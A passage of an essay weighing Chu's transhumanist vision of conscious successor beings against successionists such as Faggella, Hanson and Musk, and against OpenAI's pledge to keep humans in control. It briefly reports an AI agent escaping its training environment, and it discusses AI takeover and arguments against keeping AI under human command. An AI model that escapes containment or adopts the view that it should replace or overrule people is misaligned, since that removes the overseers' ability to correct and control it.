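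Denying destiny also protects people less than Chu supposes. Someone who thinks the future of life in the cosmos depends on human effort, and that the effort may fail, has a stronger motive to push opponents aside than someone who thinks history guarantees victory and can therefore wait. Chu has already ranked human happiness below the cosmic goal, and a fanatic who accepts that ranking could use the goal to justify almost any amount of human misery.

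Chu could draw an answer from his other views. He regards human beings as ends in themselves, and he says people should despair if a global authority took away their personal freedom. If he means that nobody may sacrifice unwilling people to the cosmic goal, his positions are consistent, since zealots may risk their own lives and money while everyone else may refuse to join them. But he would have to hold to this even if it delayed or prevented CoBe, and his readiness to accept "serious damage" suggests that he might not.

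The poor would also have good reason to suspect Chu's faith, because its leaders could afford to escape the worst of its failures. Zimmerman observes that Chu in effect appeals to scientific, industrial and financial elites, since most people will not adopt transhumanism. Chu told Junges and Gallas that the technological elite is in the vanguard but that the project needs everyone. According to the summary of the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Panel with Byron Belitsos, Jason Xu, and Ted Peters* (2014), Belitsos warned that without outreach to the poor, transhumanism might look like a tool of technological oppression.

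### Transhumanism as a secularized faith

Some scholars think transhumanism is already a kind of faith, whether or not its followers say so. In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, Hava Tirosh-Samuelson points out that transhumanists, like followers of older religions, pursue perfection and hope for transcendence, but rely on technology instead of prayer and moral discipline. She traces the idea to the biologist Julian Huxley, who published *Religion without Revelation* in 1927 and coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957. At the 2014 panel, the theologian Ted Peters described transhumanism as one of several movements in which "discarded religious beliefs come back in a disguised, scientized form".

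This criticism hardly applies to Chu, who openly asks for faith. It fits Kurzweil better, because his hope that people will escape death by copying their minds into machines is recognizably the old promise of eternal life. Chu keeps the duty to serve something greater but does not promise that reward. He also has a mystical side that Peters found missing in transhumanists, whom he thought more concerned with intelligence than with an inner sense of unity with all things. In the transcript from the Mormon Transhumanist Association, Belitsos answers Peters by bringing up Chu's book.

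Religious ancestry would not make Chu's beliefs false either. Horváth and Lovász follow the American philosopher William James, who judged religious experiences by their effects on a person's life rather than by their origins. James thought mystical experiences were brief and involuntary. Chu's merging of the self into the whole is a slow widening of interests, more like training than a vision, but the same test can apply to it. Applying it would mean looking at how people who hold his faith live, including whether they fear death less than others do and whether they treat other people any worse.

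## How Chu thinks humans should regard being surpassed

Chu asks people to take great risks for beings who will surpass them, so he also has to tell them how to feel about being surpassed. His statements from 2014 are mostly reassuring, but they address four different fears: that machines might outperform people at every kind of work, that people might lose control over the world and their own lives, that they might change so much that nobody would call them human any more, and that they might die out. These don't have to happen together. A chess champion who loses to a computer still runs her own life, and a meteor could kill everyone even if nothing had surpassed them.

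### Outperformed, overruled, changed or extinct

Chu is calmest about machines outperforming people. His essay on the Singularity compares the coming growth of intelligence to the flood of information, which people handle by taking the part they like and blissfully ignoring the rest. But unlike information, a greater intelligence can have plans that conflict with people's, and a farmer can't ignore a cleverer rival who wants the valley's water.

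In the talk that 33rd Square reports, Chu said people must start creating their successors now, or more efficient machines will gradually shrink the human role in the economy. But successors more capable than people would shrink that role too, so his remedy makes sense only if people become the successors or count the successors' achievements as their own.

Humans would lose control because a CoBe, by definition, has purposes of its own. In his book, as quoted by IEET, Chu calls it "the last great invention that humans will ever need to make". The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote nearly the same thing about an ultraintelligent machine in 1965, but on the condition that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which a CoBe would not be. Prisco describes the change as passing a baton, after which humanity's "spiritual descendants will take over". That leaves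 open whether people would still run their own affairs on Earth, which they could do only as long as the CoBes allowed it.

Chu is most encouraging when he talks about people changing. He told Junges and Gallas that the posthuman future would advance human beings rather than leave them behind, and would free them from what he calls genetic slavery. The publisher's text *About the Book* (2014) quotes him promising "a radically new human freedom". Only people who change can enjoy this freedom, though. A woman with a hereditary disease gains nothing when a laboratory builds a healthy robot. Yet in his talk, Chu said that people must eventually create a new species to succeed them. The publisher's description of the book includes both possibilities in the phrase "becoming or creating entirely new life-forms".

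Chu says very little about extinction. He writes that the human era "as we have known it" is ending, but this does not necessarily mean that humans will die out. A species can survive alongside its successors. Bacteria are still everywhere after three billion years, although the Neanderthals, our close relatives, are gone.

Chu neither predicts that CoBe will keep humans alive nor says that it should. He comes closest to the subject in an aside, while arguing that CoBe could explain its world to people through metaphors. He begins, "If the human being were kept alive as a species", and adds in brackets that this would cost infinitely less than a goldfish costs us.

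The arithmetic supports Chu. He told Junges and Gallas that superintelligent beings would find ways to use most of the Sun's energy, if not all of it. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of that energy, so leaving it its sunlight would take a far smaller share of their resources than keeping a goldfish takes of a family's. But a species that nobody values may die out even when saving it would take little. People have let many species of snails and frogs die out that they could have saved for a tiny share of the world's income. Even if superintelligent beings did look after humans, humans would survive only as long as those beings wanted them to, as a goldfish depends on its owner.

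Chu told Junges and Gallas that the fear of ruthless elimination is understandable, since people naturally dread a step into the unknown, and that the task is to educate them. He then assured readers that transhumanism does not devalue human beings. He did not say that people who stay as they are will survive. If humanity is an end as well as a means, its extinction would be a loss, but he doesn't say how large a loss he would accept for the sake of CoBe.

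### How Chu's principle ranks three futures

Chu holds that spreading life and intelligence through the universe matters more than human happiness. Humans might never create successors, yet still end poverty, cure most diseases and live well on Earth for the billion years or so before the Sun makes it too hot. That would be a triumph by the standards of most human-centered ethics. Chu would have to call it a failure, although he could grant that all those lives were worth living.

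Suppose that conscious successors spread across the galaxy while people have fewer and fewer children, until the last human dies peacefully in old age. Chu's principle ranks this future above the long, happy one on Earth. But it would rank it just as high if the successors had let people starve, because the same amount of life and intelligence would have reached the stars. To object to the starvation, Chu has to appeal to his other belief, that human beings are ends in themselves, and he gives no rule for weighing the two. If protecting the last million humans delayed the settlement of one star by a century, he could argue either for protecting them or for settling the star sooner.

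In a third future, the successors spread just as widely and humans dwindle in the same way, but the successors build, adapt and solve problems without feeling anything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared such a world to "a Disneyland without children". Chu defines a CoBe as having autonomy, intelligence, adaptability and a will to evolve, but he doesn't mention feeling. Taken literally, his definition makes this future as good as the one with conscious successors and better than a billion years of happy people, which is very hard to believe.

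Chu probably assumed that feeling would come with intelligence. He spoke to Junges and Gallas of conscious robots and the pleasures posthumans would enjoy. If he requires consciousness, the third future becomes a disaster. But then the spread of intelligence is valuable at least partly because of what the new beings experience, and happiness, human or not, moves back towards the top of his ranking. He could reply that awareness matters more than pleasure, and that a universe that understands itself is better than one that doesn't. He would still need a way to tell conscious successors from unfeeling ones before people handed anything over to them. No agreed test exists, and a machine that spoke movingly about its feelings might just have learned to do so from people.

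### Consent, precaution and creative destruction

Zimmerman expects some readers to reject Chu's goal unless billions of people give their informed consent, since pursuing it could change their lives dramatically and perhaps for the worse. A defender of Chu could reply that nobody asked the world's permission for the steam engine, and that requiring everyone's agreement would let one person stop anything. Both points are true, but the steam engine differs from Chu's project because its makers weren't trying to replace human beings.

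How much consent Chu's project needs depends on which kind of surpassing he means. An inventor doesn't need a rival's permission to outperform him. An adult can consent to editing her own genes, though not on behalf of grandchildren who might inherit the changes. But no laboratory or government has the standing to give up human control on everyone's behalf, let alone accept extinction for them. Chu wants everyone to take part in the project, but people can take part without having a say in whether it goes ahead.

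Chu objects that the precautionary principle would have blocked many of the best inventions of the past 150 years. But if one of those inventions had killed everybody, nobody would be left to count the benefits of the others. His own time scale also favours caution. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom reasoned that because galaxies last for billions of years, lowering the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom was counting worthwhile lives, but the same arithmetic applies to anyone who wants as much life as possible. Someone devoted to the cosmic goal should therefore be willing to wait a few centuries for a safer attempt. Waiting has its own dangers, and war is a more serious one than an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, which has only about a one in a million chance of happening in any given century.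 Even so, Chu's stated reason for starting now is that people are becoming obsolete, which is a concern about humans rather than the cosmos.

Zimmerman adds that economists see "creative destruction" in every significant innovation. Joseph Schumpeter popularized the phrase in 1942 to describe how new firms and methods ruin old ones. A weaver who loses his trade suffers, but he may find other work, and his children can buy cheaper cloth. Chu also uses the phrase for natural evolution, where the losers die and get no share of the gains. His promise that everyone will benefit depends on the economic meaning, but he seems to mean the biological one when he says that conscious evolution must follow nature's strategy "only with more intensity".

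The difference matters most for his rule of "negative pragmatism". If the experiments are conscious minds, getting rid of the failures means killing them. Chu has also called human beings a bottleneck, which implies that they no longer work well enough, so only his belief that they are ends in themselves keeps the rule from applying to them.

### Whether the successors could be ourselves

Prisco would avoid much of this trouble by dropping the idea of a separate species. "What's wrong with just 'humanity,' evolved?" he asks in his review. He uses the name "Cosmic Humans" for a blend of people and machines that would include artificial life with parts of human minds. He thinks people need not fear a posthuman takeover "because the post-humans will be ourselves", just as children keep their identity when they grow up.

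This would reconcile Chu's claim that a new species will succeed us with his promise that humans won't be left behind. But the comparison with growing up works only for a person who changes gradually and remembers being human. A new mind assembled from software and pieces of forty people would not be any of those people. Some people would also refuse to change, and to them the posthumans would be other people, even if some had once been their human relatives.

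The philosopher Émile Torres doubts that the shepherd would last long. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes people who want to become posthuman themselves from people who want entirely new AI systems to take over. In both cases, Torres argues, ordinary humans would die out because they would be useless to the posthumans and use up resources the posthumans could spend on something else. Torres is right that Prisco's kinder vocabulary protects nobody, but wrongly assumes that beings keep only what is useful to them. People look after elderly parents out of love, even when those parents will never work again. Human survival would depend on what our successors cared about.

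Chu's statements from 2014 don't set out a position on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values and intentions, so what follows is an inference. An AI that always deferred to people could not be a CoBe, so Chu could not want complete and permanent obedience. But if he means that human beings are ends in themselves, he should want CoBe to believe it too. He can't count on evolution to produce this belief, since a group of CoBe that spared the Earth would gain no advantage over its rivals. He would therefore have good reason to support alignment research that tries to make powerful AI systems care about people, even while opposing research that tries to keep them under human command.

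### The old doubt about feasibility

In 2014 Zimmerman thought some readers would find CoBe implausible because they doubted that artificial intelligence could be created. He expected a much better idea of whether it could within about 25 years. Less than half of that time has passed, and an AI system has already proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven since 1859. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mentions the proof and reports that the AI company Anthropic has delayed training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI may soon build more powerful versions of itself without human involvement. Anthropic's rival OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent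 escaped from its closed training environment, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Doubts that machines could rival human intellect look much weaker now than they once did, but CoBe requires more than intellect. A system can prove a famous theorem without wanting to evolve, and an agent that leaves its enclosure may do so only to finish a task someone gave it. No one has shown that such systems feel anything or could maintain themselves away from Earth.

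### Chu and the successionists

Successionism, the view that it would be good or at least acceptable for AI to take humanity's place, drew wide attention in 2025 and 2026. In September 2025, Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about what he calls a "worthy successor". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, published in May 2026, reports that former congressman Brad Carson told the guests he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called Carson brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

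The theme of another Faggella gathering, held in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, was that the goal of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" to let it decide the future of life. In the opening of a report on the event, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Faggella contrasts this "posthuman transition" with AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity". Chu drew the same contrast between a successor and a servant.

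Faggella is more selective about successors than Chu. In his essays, he names the two traits of a worthy successor as consciousness and autopoiesis, and he discussed both with Wright (2026) in *AI After Us*. Autopoiesis is a term from biology for the way living things keep making themselves. Faggella uses it for a capacity to go on developing new powers, which is close to the will to evolve in Chu's definition. The consciousness test rules out the unfeeling successors that Chu's definition lets in. Faggella titled an interview with the astronomer Martin Rees on his podcast, *The Trajectory*, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", but consciousness can't be enough by itself, because a conscious being can be cruel.

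Faggella's test also requires someone to judge a proposed successor before the handover, when they could still reject it. Chu would rather let many experiments run and let evolution select among them, which is a poor method if the first successful experiment can prevent people from stopping it.

The economist Robin Hanson is closer to Chu in some ways. In Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview from about 2026, he presents AI as humanity's descendants. Farmers replaced foragers and industrial societies replaced farmers, so he expects a more capable form to dominate again. He advises the older kind of people to join the new world as best they can. He doesn't mind if his descendants reject his values. He wants civilization to grow in capacity, wisdom and extent, as long as its members find their lives about as happy or meaningful as most humans have.

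That last condition sets Hanson well apart from Chu. Hanson wants growth because it means more lives worth living, so he would count a galaxy of unfeeling machines as a failure, however far they spread. He also doesn't need a cosmic duty or a new faith, because he is mostly making a forecast. But his historical comparison is less comforting than he makes it sound. Some foragers took up farming, but farmers drove many others off their land, and even the winners were still human beings who loved their children.

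Elon Musk put a similar view more bluntly in an October 2026 post, quoted by Torres (2026) in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, which said that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then has nothing left to do. Chu gives humanity a similar job, but by calling it "also" a means, he implies that it is an end in itself too, which a bootloader is not.

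These resemblances don't show that Chu influenced anyone. Hanson was writing about computer copies of human brains in 1994, twenty years before Chu's book. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit offers another explanation in his essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He argues that the dangers of AI are painful to think about, so people will be drawn to ideologies that present replacement by AI as "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". Chu presents it as desirable and asks for heroism, though he denies that it is inevitable. Some readers may find his vision comforting, but that isn't evidence that it is true or false.

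### Keeping humans in control

Some people who build AI already expect to lose control of it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who said that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, officially reject that future. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, they write that AI should maximize human empowerment. Constantin quotes their pledge that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control by building it. They therefore prefer a future in which humans flourish without successors to one in which successors take charge, the reverse of Chu's ranking. They also don't think giving the machine good values would be enough. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls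 for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control".

Chu could answer that control has no value if people use it only to stay comfortable. But giving up control is irreversible, and people who keep it can still decide to create successors later. Even someone who shares Chu's goal should value that option if they aren't sure which successors would be worth having.

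Keeping the pledge would be harder than making it. Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and to show they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that didn't. They say the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Human enhancement, one of Chu's routes to the posthuman era, could therefore let them accept much more capable machines while people stayed in charge.
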